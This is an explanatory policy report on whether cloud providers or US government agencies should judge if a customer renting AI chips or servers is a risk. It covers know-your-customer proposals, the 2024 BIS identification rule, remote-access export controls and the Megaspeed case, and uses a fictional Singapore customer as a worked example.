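# Who should judge whether a cloud computing customer is a risk: the provider or the government?

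## What is a customer risk assessment, and who could carry it out?

A customer risk assessment means finding out who wants to rent computing power and deciding whether that customer is too dangerous to serve. Cloud companies have long done parts of this work to protect themselves against fraud and unpaid bills. Governments want it done because hackers can launch attacks from rented servers, and companies barred by US export rules from buying advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips can try to rent them instead, in their own name or through a front. Since 2021 the United States has been working out how much checking to require of cloud companies. It has not settled whether the cloud company or a government agency, using information from the company, should judge whether a given customer is too dangerous.

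### How a customer rents computing power

Most of the renting that worries governments is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which a customer rents raw computing, storage or networking over the internet from a provider's data centers. The provider looks after the buildings, electricity and chips, while the customer controls the operating system, stored data and programs. In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed a broad definition of IaaS. The definition includes free trials, virtual servers that share one physical machine among several customers, and whole machines reserved for a single customer.

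Providers range from Amazon, Microsoft and Google to neoclouds, which are newer and usually smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. AI developers often rent chips because training a large model takes a great many in one place, and few developers can pay up front to build such a facility, as Heim, Fist and colleagues explain in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024).

How much a provider learns about a new customer depends on the size of the order. For a small server, an email address and a means of payment are normally enough, according to industry comments BIS summarized in its 2024 proposal, and providers collect no uniform set of data beyond that. For large AI orders, customers want thousands of scarce chips linked together, as Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. These orders run to tens of millions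 of dollars and usually go through a sales team, which may already look into the customer to make sure the provider gets paid.

Many customers never deal with the provider. They buy from a reseller, a person or company that holds an account with a provider and sells some or all of the capacity to others. The provider's customer is then the reseller, not the party doing the computing. The provider can see the machines at work but may not know who is using them, which the reseller may know if it asked.

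Customer verification, also called "know your customer" (KYC), a term from banking, means collecting and checking information about who a customer is and who owns it. When the customer is a company, verification also has to identify the people behind it, because the company's name alone reveals little. Under the 2024 proposal, a "beneficial owner" would be any individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or holds at least 25 percent of it.

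### What governments fear

Cyberattacks were the original worry. BIS wrote in 2024 that foreign hackers had used rented US servers to steal trade secrets and other sensitive data, to spy, and to threaten critical infrastructure. They could then move quickly to replacement servers, so closing an account after an attack does little to stop them. When foreign resellers don't track customers' identities, investigators with a court order find nothing to collect. Such an attack may need only a few ordinary servers, the kind of rental about which providers ask the fewest questions.

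A second fear is that Chinese companies could use advanced AI chips through the cloud. The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022, but the original controls covered the chips themselves. Egan and Heim observed in 2023 that a Chinese company could still use them remotely, with no formal mechanism for oversight. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close part of that gap with a remote access rule. The rule aims to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centers in third countries, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

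Front companies make both problems harder, because a rule that bars a named party fails if the party uses another name. The public record may contain little useful information even about a very large firm. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer, is under investigation in the United States over whether it diverted AI chips to China. It says that it complies with US export controls. In *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*, Liang (2026) reports visiting the registered address of Megaspeed's only shareholder, a holding company called Swiftdata, and finding an interior design firm. The firm's co-founder said he had worked there for more than four years and had never heard of Swiftdata. Megaspeed's total assets had grown from US$32.9 million in 2023 to almost US$3 billion in 2024. Megaspeed bought chips and rented out access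 to them, so it was a cloud provider rather than a cloud customer, but a provider checking an unfamiliar company has to rely on the same kind of record.

### A fictional customer and five tasks

Suppose that a company registered in Singapore eight months ago orders 1,024 recent AI chips for six months through a reseller. A holding company owns all its shares, and nobody can trace the ownership any further. Such a company would not be unusual. Its order comes to roughly 4.5 million chip-hours, or about $13 million at an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour. Heim and colleagues estimated in 2024 that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the order is far too small for that. It would be enough to train a respectable specialized model or to run an existing one for many users.

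Each of these features has an innocent explanation. All start-ups are young, a reseller may offer a better price or local billing, and investors use holding companies for tax and privacy. The Singapore address proves little either way. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) describes Chinese firms setting up offices in Singapore to reduce their risk from tension between China and the United States. Both an ordinary exporter and a front for an embargoed buyer could have that motive. Egan and Heim list possible warning signs for providers, and the fictional company clearly shows only one of them, an unclear source of funding.

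Dealing with this customer involves five separate tasks.

1. Collecting identity data. The minimum in the 2024 proposal was a name, an address, the means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers, and the internet addresses from which the customer uses the account. Here the reseller, which took the order, would hold most of it.
2. Verifying the data. Someone compares what the customer wrote with company registers, documents and payment details. For the fictional company the register confirms that it exists and that the holding company owns it, and there the trail stops.
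3. Watching usage. Providers already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it, and many also track power draw and traffic between machines. Heim and colleagues think that these records are probably enough to recognize large-scale training without looking at the customer's code or data.
4. Judging the risk. Someone decides whether the facts, taken together, make this customer too dangerous to serve.
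5. Acting on the judgment. The provider can refuse the order, limit it, stop a particular job, close the account or report the customer to the authorities. It can also change its mind later. Egan and Heim stress this advantage over selling chips, which a government cannot call back once they have left the country.

This division draws on Heim and colleagues, who sort a provider's possible roles in overseeing AI into securing its infrastructure, record keeping, verification and enforcement, and treat reporting to the government as a separate matter. They separate verification from enforcement because a provider may refuse a customer on the basis of something it never checked and could not have checked, such as intelligence from a law enforcement agency. They give the risk judgment, the fourth task, no heading of its own, but it falls between verification and enforcement.

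### Two ways to divide the work

At one extreme, the state sets the standard and the provider does all five tasks. Banks work roughly this way. According to Egan and Heim, US financial institutions must run a customer identification program, assess risk, look more closely at customers who seem riskier, identify beneficial owners, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. The law prescribes the process, but the bank judges each customer itself.

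At the other extreme, the provider only collects identity data and usage records and passes them to an agency. The agency compares them with its own files, decides whether the customer is a risk, and tells the provider what to do.

| Task | The provider judges | An agency judges |
|---|---|---|
| Collect identity data | Provider or reseller | Provider or reseller, which sends the data on |
| Verify it | Provider, to a state standard | Agency |
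| Watch usage | Provider | Provider keeps the records, agency reads them |
| Judge the risk | Provider | Agency |
| Act | Provider refuses, limits or reports | Agency orders, provider carries out the order |

Real proposals usually divide the assessment between the government and the provider. Egan and Heim would have the government describe a "high-risk" customer and the provider report anyone who fits the description. The government could then order the provider to stop the service. Under this arrangement, the government makes part of the judgment in advance, for all customers, and the provider makes the rest when it decides whether a particular company fits. How much the provider has to decide depends on the wording of the description. If it is a list of banned names, the provider has almost nothing to decide except whether two names belong to the same party. Much more judgment is needed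 to apply a phrase Egan and Heim use, "strong links to a country of concern".

### Why the argument is about the fourth task

For most of the other work, the provider is the obvious candidate. It or its resellers open the accounts, and its machines generate the usage records. Only the provider can cut off a customer directly, so even an agency with full power to decide would need its cooperation. Heim and colleagues rate record keeping and the closing of accounts as "highly feasible" with the tools providers have now, and identity verification as likely feasible for customers who use computing on a large scale. People disagree about how much data providers should collect and who should pay for it, and an agency could take over some of the verification. But verification mostly involves questions with definite answers, such as whether a company is on the register.

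No document settles whether a customer is a risk, as Megaspeed again illustrates. Liang notes that its auditors had given it unqualified opinions, the most favorable kind. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports the Singapore prime minister's account that the authorities investigated a former Megaspeed chief executive, then released the executive because they found no basis for prosecution. The company is still under investigation there. On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department nevertheless moved to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its public list of foreign parties to which exports need a license.

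These outcomes do not contradict one another, because each institution was answering a different question. An auditor examines accounts, and a prosecutor examines evidence of a crime under local law. BIS acted on a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of chips, according to the filing quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). This was a forecast and did not require a finding that diversion had taken place.

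Private firms make such forecasts too. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list in June 2025, some seventeen months before the government's listing, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Nvidia may not have acted unprompted, since US investigators had asked for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. The episode shows that a seller can refuse a customer long before an agency publishes a decision, but it is weaker evidence that a seller would have done so on its own initiative.

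A provider and an agency could therefore have the same file on the fictional company and still decide differently. If they wrongly accept a front company, an embargoed buyer gets up to six months of computing before anyone cuts off its access. If they wrongly refuse a real start-up, it loses the machines its business depends on and perhaps never learns why.

Government agencies and providers each have advantages as judges. Agencies may hold secret intelligence that they are reluctant to show a provider, such as a link between the holding company and a foreign army. The provider also has a commercial incentive to approve the customer, since it and the reseller stand to share about $13 million if the order goes through and get nothing if it does not. But the provider can see how the customer's workload behaves from day to day, while an agency would learn this only from records someone sends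 it. When every provider judges alone, each repeats checks that a single agency could make once, and a customer rejected by one provider can try another.

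## What answers have been proposed, and by whom?

The cloud industry argues that providers should keep judging customers themselves, by methods they choose. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel of industry executives that advises the US president, stated this position most fully in 2023. President Trump had ordered the Commerce Department in January 2021 to make infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers verify the identity of foreign customers. Nearly two years later, with no rule yet in force, the White House asked the committee how to stop foreign hackers from abusing American servers.

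### Providers judge by their own methods

Many providers already screen customers, as NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) explains. They block automated sign-ups and known fraud patterns. They may also refuse an applicant whose mailing address is in a different country from its internet address or phone number. Some providers rent new customers only a little computing at first and more as they earn trust. Others use software trained on the records of past fraudulent customers to reject applicants or give them a trust score. The industry calls these checks "risk-based" because they vary with the likelihood and kind of abuse.

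NSTAC concluded that compulsory identity checks on foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" the abuse. The hackers who most worry investigators can pass as Americans by using US internet addresses, phone numbers and street addresses, or can take over somebody else's account. A rule aimed only at foreigners gives them another reason to do so. The committee wanted officials and companies to write down the industry's best practices together. The Commerce Department could then use its existing power under the 2021 order to exempt providers that followed them from the identity checks.

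According to *White House Advisory Committee Recommends Ways to Combat Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure* (Edwards, 2024), the committee passed the draft unanimously. But executives from Amazon and Broadcom chaired the subcommittee that wrote it, its members included employees of Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and the White House had asked for ideas that kept "a voluntary, private sector-driven operational model". The committee also had little evidence to go on. It heard of no rigorous study of the options, and one government official told it that he or she had no data on whether identity checks would help. It judged the industry's own methods more leniently, crediting them with raising attackers' costs even though they may not end the abuse. Identity checks would presumably raise those costs too.

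### Identity checks will miss capable attackers

Trade groups and think tanks used the committee's conclusion to argue against the 2024 proposed identification rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) cited the committee in its comments, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting and domain companies, quoted the finding in full. The Coalition called the rule a "hunch" and asked Commerce to withdraw it, or at least to promise not to penalize providers with reasonable risk-based programs. It also thought Commerce had badly underestimated the rule's cost.

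The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* that the customers the government most wants to find are the most likely to evade identity checks. They will use stolen payment details, hide behind shell companies or buy accounts that have already passed. ITIF also argued that providers can't tell which customers are foreign without making Americans prove that they are American, so checks meant for foreigners would have to cover everyone. It doubted that the checks would have stopped Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers who used valid accounts and stayed inside some American networks for at least five years.

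If this is right, it matters less who judges the customer, because the judge will be looking at false papers. ITIF would rather have companies and agencies continuously exchange information about attacks. It rejected suspicious activity reports, the confidential reports that banks must file when they suspect a crime, as a model for the cloud. A bank sees the transactions it reports on, but a provider generally can't see what its customers do inside the machines they rent.

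The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a robust criminal trade in credentials for cloud accounts, often dormant ones. But the objection is much stronger for small servers than for large AI orders. Somebody who needs a server for an afternoon can use a stolen credit card, but nobody rents a thousand AI chips for six months that way. A large buyer with something to hide needs a company, a bank account and a plausible story, which take time to set up and leave records. Shell companies remain a serious problem, as Swiftdata's address shows, but there are far fewer large buyers to investigate.

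### Providers report, and the government decides

Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme focuses on those few large buyers. The government, working with industry, would set a threshold measured in total computing operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then among the leading models, an amount only a handful of customers would reach. A provider can calculate each customer's running total from the chip-hours it bills, and would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without having been through the checks would lose access.

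The provider's checks would resemble those a bank makes on its customers. It would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and senior managers, and the identity and nationality of the beneficial owners, and compare them with government registers. It would also ask what the computing is for and, where relevant, who is subleasing it. A new unit in the Commerce Department would receive the provider's reports on high-risk customers and order any cut-off of service. The provider would keep monitoring customers, because a customer that planned only to run a model may turn out to be training one.

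Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese use of American cloud services. They thought it would cost US companies business and push China to develop its own chips or rent elsewhere, and preferred targeted controls. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also thought measures aimed at specific problematic actors in China might be more workable.

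The scheme has weak points, some of which Egan and Heim acknowledge. A provider often can't confirm what a customer says the computing is for. A customer can stay under the threshold by splitting its work among several accounts or companies. Providers could catch this by sharing information, but antitrust law may restrict what competitors tell each other, so Egan and Heim want official guidance on what is allowed. They also expect some providers to ignore the rules unless penalties are enforced. US regulators didn't enforce bank reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

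Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had publicly called for customer verification in advanced AI, while a Microsoft employee sat on the subcommittee that thought identity checks wouldn't work against hackers. The two positions are compatible, because checking a few very large AI customers is far less work for Microsoft than checking every foreigner who wants a small server.

### Providers as intermediaries

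A year later Egan and Heim, with six co-authors, proposed a wider role for providers. They compare providers to airlines, which keep records on passengers, check their identities and refuse to board them after specified violations. A provider would protect its customers' AI models from theft and record how much computing each customer used. It would verify, for example, that a developer had reported a large training run when the law required it. It could also refuse service to a developer without a required license.

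In that last role, the provider checks whether the customer has permission rather than judging whether the customer is dangerous, because a legislature or an agency has already decided who may develop which systems. This takes pressure off the provider, but it works only where clear rules exist. Heim and colleagues also want record keeping and verification to cover American customers who use computing on the scale of the leading AI developers. The executive order they took as their example, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, dealt only with foreign customers.

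Providers can't do everything on this list yet. Even if they recognize a large training run, they can't tell what data went into the model or whether the customer tested it for dangerous abilities, unless the customer gives them access to its code and data. Some of the largest AI developers own their data centers or have close partnerships with a provider. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to these arrangements, so some companies would be checking themselves or their business partners.

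### The government licenses access in advance

Other proposals would have an agency decide before the customer gets any computing. They rely mainly on the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would clearly empower BIS to control remote access to chips through the cloud. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, writes in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that BIS had told companies in advisory opinions since 2009 that its powers didn't cover cloud services. Using reported figures, IAPS calculated that renting chips through the cloud could increase China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60 percent in 2026.

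In February 2026 the head of Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and three others from policy organizations urged the Senate to pass the bill. They pointed out that Tencent, a Chinese technology company that can't buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, had secured the use of 15,000 of them through Datasection, a Japanese provider, without breaking the export rules then in force. The signers stressed that the bill creates the power to make new restrictions but doesn't impose any itself.

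IAPS supports the bill but wants the Senate to change its scope. The Senate text covers only IaaS, so a Chinese company could train its model on a managed platform, where the provider runs more of the software, and stay outside the law. The House text appears to reach ordinary online software as well, which could let BIS control who uses American AI models. IAPS recommends adding managed platforms and warns that too broad a definition would give the executive branch sweeping power over low-risk services.

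The Tencent case is a good argument for licensing known Chinese companies. The location of Tencent's headquarters is well known, so a provider would know that it needed a license and BIS would know whom it was judging. But we can learn little from the case about a customer that hides its owner.

### Who has changed position

The US government has changed its position the most. In May 2025 BIS said it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide chip licensing that the government never enforced. But the administration then applied many of the same customer verification requirements country by country or case by case, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). For example, exporters seeking licenses to sell certain chips to China had to require customer checks.

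In November 2026 the government went further without waiting for the Senate. BIS now requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that the document introducing these controls also formally scrapped the Diffusion Rule. BIS stressed that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the Diffusion Rule. BIS once said it had no power over cloud services, but it now regulates them through the chips they use.

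### What happens to the Singapore customer

The designs would treat the fictional Singapore company, with its untraceable owner and its six-month order for 1,024 chips, quite differently.

| Design | Who decides | On what information | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own program (NSTAC) | Reseller, then provider | Payment, contact details, the reseller's record | Minutes to days |
| Report and order (Egan and Heim) | Provider decides whether to report, Commerce whether to cut off | Owners, directors, stated purpose, running total of computing | Provider before the threshold, Commerce after a review |
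| License (November 2026 remote access rule) | Provider decides whether the ultimate parent is Chinese, BIS whether to grant a license | Ownership records, then the government's own files | Days without a license, weeks or months with one |

Under its own program, the provider would probably accept the order. It checks for fraud at sign-up and then monitors for attacks and unpaid bills, so a front company that pays on time and attacks nobody looks like a good customer, particularly when it comes through a reseller the provider already trusts.

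The result under the Egan and Heim scheme depends on the chips. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so the whole order comes to at most 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training run at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the company would set off the 50 percent warning in its fourth month and finish at about 80 percent of the threshold, without facing the full checks. With Blackwell chips, which are more than twice as fast, it would cross the threshold during the fourth month. The provider would have to ask about the holding company before then, report the unclear source of funds and wait to see whether Commerce ordered a cut-off. Egan and Heim expected most customers to fall far below the threshold or far above it, and this one does neither. If the government had since raised the threshold to match the leading models of 2026, the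 company would not come close to it.

The November 2026 rule has a much lower threshold, which Stan gives as 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power in US export rules. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the order of 1,024 comes to about 16 million. That is enough to need a license if the company's ultimate parent is Chinese. A data center that was already serving such a company when the rule took effect on 19 November has 90 days to get a license, until mid-February 2027.

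But BIS judges the customer only if someone applies for the license, and ownership can be traced only as far as the holding company. If the provider treats the customer as Singaporean, BIS may never learn about them. If the provider suspects a Chinese parent, it can apply, refuse the order or ask for more documents, and the customer may go to a provider that asks fewer questions.

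## Who would judge the customer under the identification rule proposed in 2024?

Under the identification rule proposed in 2024, a cloud provider would decide whether a foreign customer is who it claims to be, and the Secretary of Commerce would decide whether the customer is malicious. The rule has apparently never taken effect. But its drafters had to settle many details that the think tanks could leave open, and the gaps in the rule show where it is hard to divide the work this way.

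### Two presidential orders

The identity checks on foreign customers come from Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. The order also required the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations for barring foreign hackers, or customers in whole countries from which many hackers operate, from American cloud accounts. Its legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which extended the identity checks to the customers of foreign resellers and required Commerce to make providers report foreigners who train large AI models.

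Commerce had already asked for public comments in September 2021 and received 21. Many commenters wanted a broad definition of a provider, to catch as much hacking as possible, while others wanted to exclude companies that sell only platforms or finished software. Commenters generally supported verifying every prospective customer, according to the summary that the Bureau of Industry and Security published with the proposal. Some asked Commerce to let each provider adjust its checks to its own risks, and Commerce largely agreed. Trade groups were much more critical of the proposal in 2024, perhaps because they now had specific duties to object to.

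### The provider decides who the customer is

Each provider would write its own customer identification program, setting out what it asks customers, how it checks the answers and what it does when a check fails. A foreign company would have to identify its beneficial owners and give its contact and payment details, the country where it is legally established and the places from which it would use the service. The Commerce Department left out national identity numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome.

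Providers could rely on documents, other evidence or both, as long as they formed a "reasonable belief" about the customer's true identity. The Commerce Department expected this check to take an employee about 20 minutes per customer on average. An employee could compare a form with a company register in that time, but could hardly find out who controls a foreign holding company.

Commerce's "risk-based" approach was narrower than the industry's checks against abuse. It tied the effort a provider should make to identify a customer to the services the provider sells, how customers open accounts, the identity data available and the customer base. The standard does not require the provider to ask whether a correctly identified customer is hostile. In its cost analysis, Commerce assumed that providers would compare customers with government lists of known malicious hackers, but it did not write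 that duty into the rule.

The scheme would no longer cover a customer once the provider had established that the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. An owner could count as a beneficial owner by holding a 25 percent stake or by having "substantial control". An American-registered company with five foreign owners holding 20 percent each would have no beneficial owner under the ownership test, so the provider would have to decide whether any of the five had substantial control. Commerce asked the public how to define that term.

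### What Commerce would learn

The provider would keep the customer's identity data until two years after the account was closed or last used. Investigators could demand the data through the courts if they suspected that the account was hosting an attack. One stated purpose of the rule was to make such requests easier.

Each year, the provider would send Commerce a form describing how it verifies identities, detects malicious activity and reports that activity to the authorities. It would also give the number of its customers, a list of its foreign resellers and the number of foreign accounts it had failed to verify. For each unverified account, it would state the opening date, its next steps and the date it would close the account if the checks kept failing, but not the customer's name.

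Commerce could also request a copy of the program, which the provider would have to supply within ten days, and tell the provider what to fix. It could choose which providers to assess more closely and ask for an audit. A new provider would have to file its form before serving any foreign customer. Under these provisions Commerce would judge the providers and would rarely see an individual customer's file.

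The main exception was for large AI models. A provider would have 15 days to report a foreign customer's transaction that had resulted, or could result, in the training of a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would name the customer and its owners and include payment details and internet addresses. The provider would also estimate the number of computing operations, give the dates of the training run and describe how the trained model was protected from theft.

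Providers would have to report whenever they had "knowledge" of such a transaction. The word has its export-law meaning, so a provider that ignored obvious signs would count as knowing. In one of Commerce's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own cloud service. If the investor has reason to believe the foreign company will use the credits to train such a model, it has to report the deal.

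Whether a provider had to report a customer would depend on the model, and the provider would not need to suspect the customer of anything. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions separately, possibly including an amount of computing, so the rule alone doesn't settle whether a provider would have to report the fictional Singapore company.

After receiving a report, Commerce could ask further questions, but the AI provisions gave it no direct power to stop the training run. It could recommend precautions to the provider, or review the transaction under separate rules on the security of technology supply chains.

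### The Secretary decides who is malicious

The Secretary's own powers over customers are two "special measures". The first applies to a foreign person who has a pattern of using American IaaS for hacking, or of reselling it to people who do. The Secretary could prohibit all US providers from giving that person an account, or set conditions on the account. The second applies to a foreign jurisdiction where a significant number of people obtain or resell American IaaS for hacking, and it could affect any foreign customer there.

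Commerce could open an investigation on its own or after a referral from another agency or a provider. The Secretary of Commerce would consult the heads of the main security and foreign policy agencies, including the director of national intelligence, and would need "reasonable grounds" for the decision. In a case about a person, the Secretary would weigh the hacking against the person's legitimate business and consider whether milder steps would be enough. In a case about a country, the Secretary would consider whether the United States had a legal assistance treaty with it and whether American investigators had obtained information there. The Secretary would also consider the burden on US providers and honest customers.

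No provider could make this full risk judgment alone, because it doesn't know how many attacks have come through its competitors and has no reason to weigh the effects on foreign policy. The Secretary of Commerce would have to publish an unclassified summary of the reasons for the measure, which would lapse after 365 days unless Commerce renewed it.

The starting date is less clear. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in the proposal that a decision would take effect 30 days after publication. Under the text of the rule, the Secretary imposes the measure immediately, but no provider has to act on it for 180 days. Six months' notice is reasonable for a ban on a whole country, because many honest customers would have to move their data and software. For a single hacker, it would nearly defeat the purpose, since BIS had justified the rule by how quickly hackers move to replacement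 servers. Even an immediate ban would work only if providers recognized the hacker under a new name, so the effect of the Secretary's judgment depends on the identity checks.

The five tasks in assessing a customer would divide as follows.

| Task | Provider | Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| Collect identity data | Collects and keeps it, or makes its foreign resellers do so | Sets the minimum |
| Verify it | Chooses the methods and forms a "reasonable belief" | Inspects the program and orders corrections |
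| Watch usage | Describes its detection tools, reports large AI training runs | Reads the reports and asks questions |
| Judge the risk | Judges doubtful identities and risky resellers | Judges which persons and countries are malicious |
| Act | Refuses, restricts or closes accounts under its own procedure | Prohibits accounts or attaches conditions |

### When a provider has doubts but no order

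If the fictional Singapore company placed its order under this rule, the reseller would check the company's identity. An American reseller would count as a provider and need its own program, though it could adopt the program of the company whose service it sells. A foreign reseller would also need a program, and the provider would be responsible to Commerce for that program.

The company names its holding company, not an individual, as its owner. Nobody can trace the ownership further, so the reseller cannot reasonably believe that it knows who is behind its customer. Commerce's proposal would not require the reseller to refuse the customer, but the reseller's program would need a procedure that covers when to refuse, what the customer may do while the checks continue, when to close the account, and what help an honest customer can get. One reseller might turn the company away the same day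 while another accepts it on restricted terms and monitors it closely, and both could be complying with the rule.

Other passages make the answer less certain. The provider must have procedures for verifying a customer "prior to opening the Account", yet it may set terms for a customer who uses the account during verification. It must tell Commerce when it will close an unverified account, which suggests that it must eventually close such accounts, but its procedure may provide for extra monitoring instead. BIS asked for comments on whether to allow any access before verification. This matters for a six-month order, because if the reseller opens the account and keeps asking for documents, Commerce may first learn of the problem from an annual form that arrives after the company has finished its work.

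The outcome is no better if the identity checks succeed. Suppose the company proves its owner's identity with a genuine passport, but the provider suspects that he is standing in for an embargoed Chinese buyer. The provider has completed its identity checks and can refuse the business, as sellers usually may, or refer the company to the Secretary, who would have no deadline for deciding.

The Secretary of Commerce could not use special measures against a front company that quietly trains a model on rented chips for an embargoed buyer. Those measures cover "malicious cyber-enabled activities", which means attempts to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers or information, and training a model is not such an attempt. The proposed rule was aimed mainly at hackers. Commerce would learn of such a company mostly through the AI report, if its model were large enough.

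The rule would mainly penalize providers that broke its procedures. A provider could be liable for having no program, missing a certification or failing to report an AI training run it should have known about. The maximum civil penalty would be $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was larger. On the fictional company's $13 million order, that would be about $26 million. Willful violations could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

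A provider that had checked a hacker properly would not be liable merely because the hacker fooled it. But Commerce would decide afterwards whether the check had been good enough, using a standard of reasonableness that it left largely to providers to interpret. This helps explain why the Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked for a promise not to penalize reasonable programs. A provider would face no penalty for turning away an honest start-up, so one worried about Commerce's view would have a reason to refuse doubtful customers.

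The rule would also not cover some sellers. Commerce agreed with several commenters that a foreign subsidiary of an American provider is not itself a US provider, so a Singapore subsidiary would be covered only if it resold its parent's service. A foreign company that rented out its own chips abroad, as Megaspeed did, would not be covered.

### Where providers would judge the danger themselves

The proposed rule would not keep identity and danger separate for foreign resellers. A provider would have to take steps to close a reseller's account if it received evidence that the reseller had no working program or was making no good-faith effort to prevent hacking. It would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, or if continuing the relationship "otherwise increases the risk" of malicious use.

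Commerce set no threshold for that last condition. Almost any reseller adds some risk, so a literal reading would end most reselling. On a more sensible reading, the provider has to judge how much risk is too much, with no guidance from Commerce and a penalty if it misjudges. Closing a reseller's account would also cut off everyone who bought through it, most of whom may have done nothing wrong.

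Providers could also choose to take on more of the risk judgment. The Secretary could exempt a provider from the identification program if it had a good program for deterring abuse. To qualify, the provider would list "Red Flags" (patterns or activities that suggest possible hacking), such as suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity or a warning from a victim or the police. It would watch for these signs and respond by monitoring the account, contacting the customer, closing the account or notifying law enforcement. It could also decide that no response was necessary.

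The proposed exemption was close to what the industry panel had asked for in 2023. A provider with an ordinary identification program would mainly have to find out who the customer is, while an exempt provider would have to work out what the customer is doing and decide whether it is dangerous. The exempt provider's work would arguably be more useful against hackers, who can buy a clean identity more easily than they can hide an attack from the company whose machines they are using.

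The standards for an exemption were also vague. The Secretary would ask whether a program was "sufficiently robust" and suited to the provider's size, but the proposal offered no way to measure either. The Secretary would also consider whether the provider shared data through an industry consortium and how far it cooperated with investigators. BIS called this cooperation voluntary, but refusing would hurt a provider's chances of an exemption. The Secretary could revoke an exemption at any time, and exempt providers would still have to report large AI training runs. In 2021, some commenters had opposed any exemptions because they thought these would undermine the order's purpose.

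Commerce also asked for comments on making every provider report its red flags to a government agency, but did not include this requirement in the proposed rule. It would have resembled banks' duty to file suspicious activity reports, and it would have shifted more of the risk judgment from providers to the agency.

### What remains in December 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the presidential instruction behind the AI training reports and the detailed duties for foreign resellers. He left in place his own Executive Order 13984, which supports the identity checks and the special measures. That order told the Secretary to propose regulations, and Commerce did so in January 2024, but a proposed rule is not binding, whether or not the agency formally withdraws it. The order can therefore remain in effect without any provider having to verify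 a customer.

Commerce appears never to have finalized the rule. A draft bill by Representative Josh Gottheimer, prepared for the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) and dated 11 January 2026, would give the department 180 days to write rules requiring providers to verify their foreign customers. That requirement would probably be unnecessary if such rules were already in force.

The draft keeps the basic split but sends more information to the government. Providers would verify identities. If an entity "associated with a specified foreign entity" was using their service, they would have to send the verification to the intelligence agencies and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. "Specified foreign entity" is a tax code term that covers companies controlled from China, among others. The Secretary of Commerce would work with those agencies to decide whether such a customer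 was using the service for malicious cyber activity. If so, the Secretary would have to prohibit the use, whereas the 2024 proposal let the Secretary choose whether to do so.

Gottheimer's draft would leave providers with a harder judgment than the 2024 proposal would. It does not define "associated", so a provider would have to decide whether a customer's links to a Chinese company were close enough to report. The provider would have little information for judging the fictional Singapore company.

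The draft's title is also about foreign entities that train AI models in US data centers, but the mandatory ban applies only to malicious cyber activity. A Chinese company training an ordinary commercial model might end up in the intelligence agencies' files and still keep its account. The draft would also have Commerce and the cybersecurity agency study whether the government could screen customers before they get access. Such screening would give an agency the first decision.

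The House has given more support to export licensing. On 12 January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The act would not itself set up an identification program.

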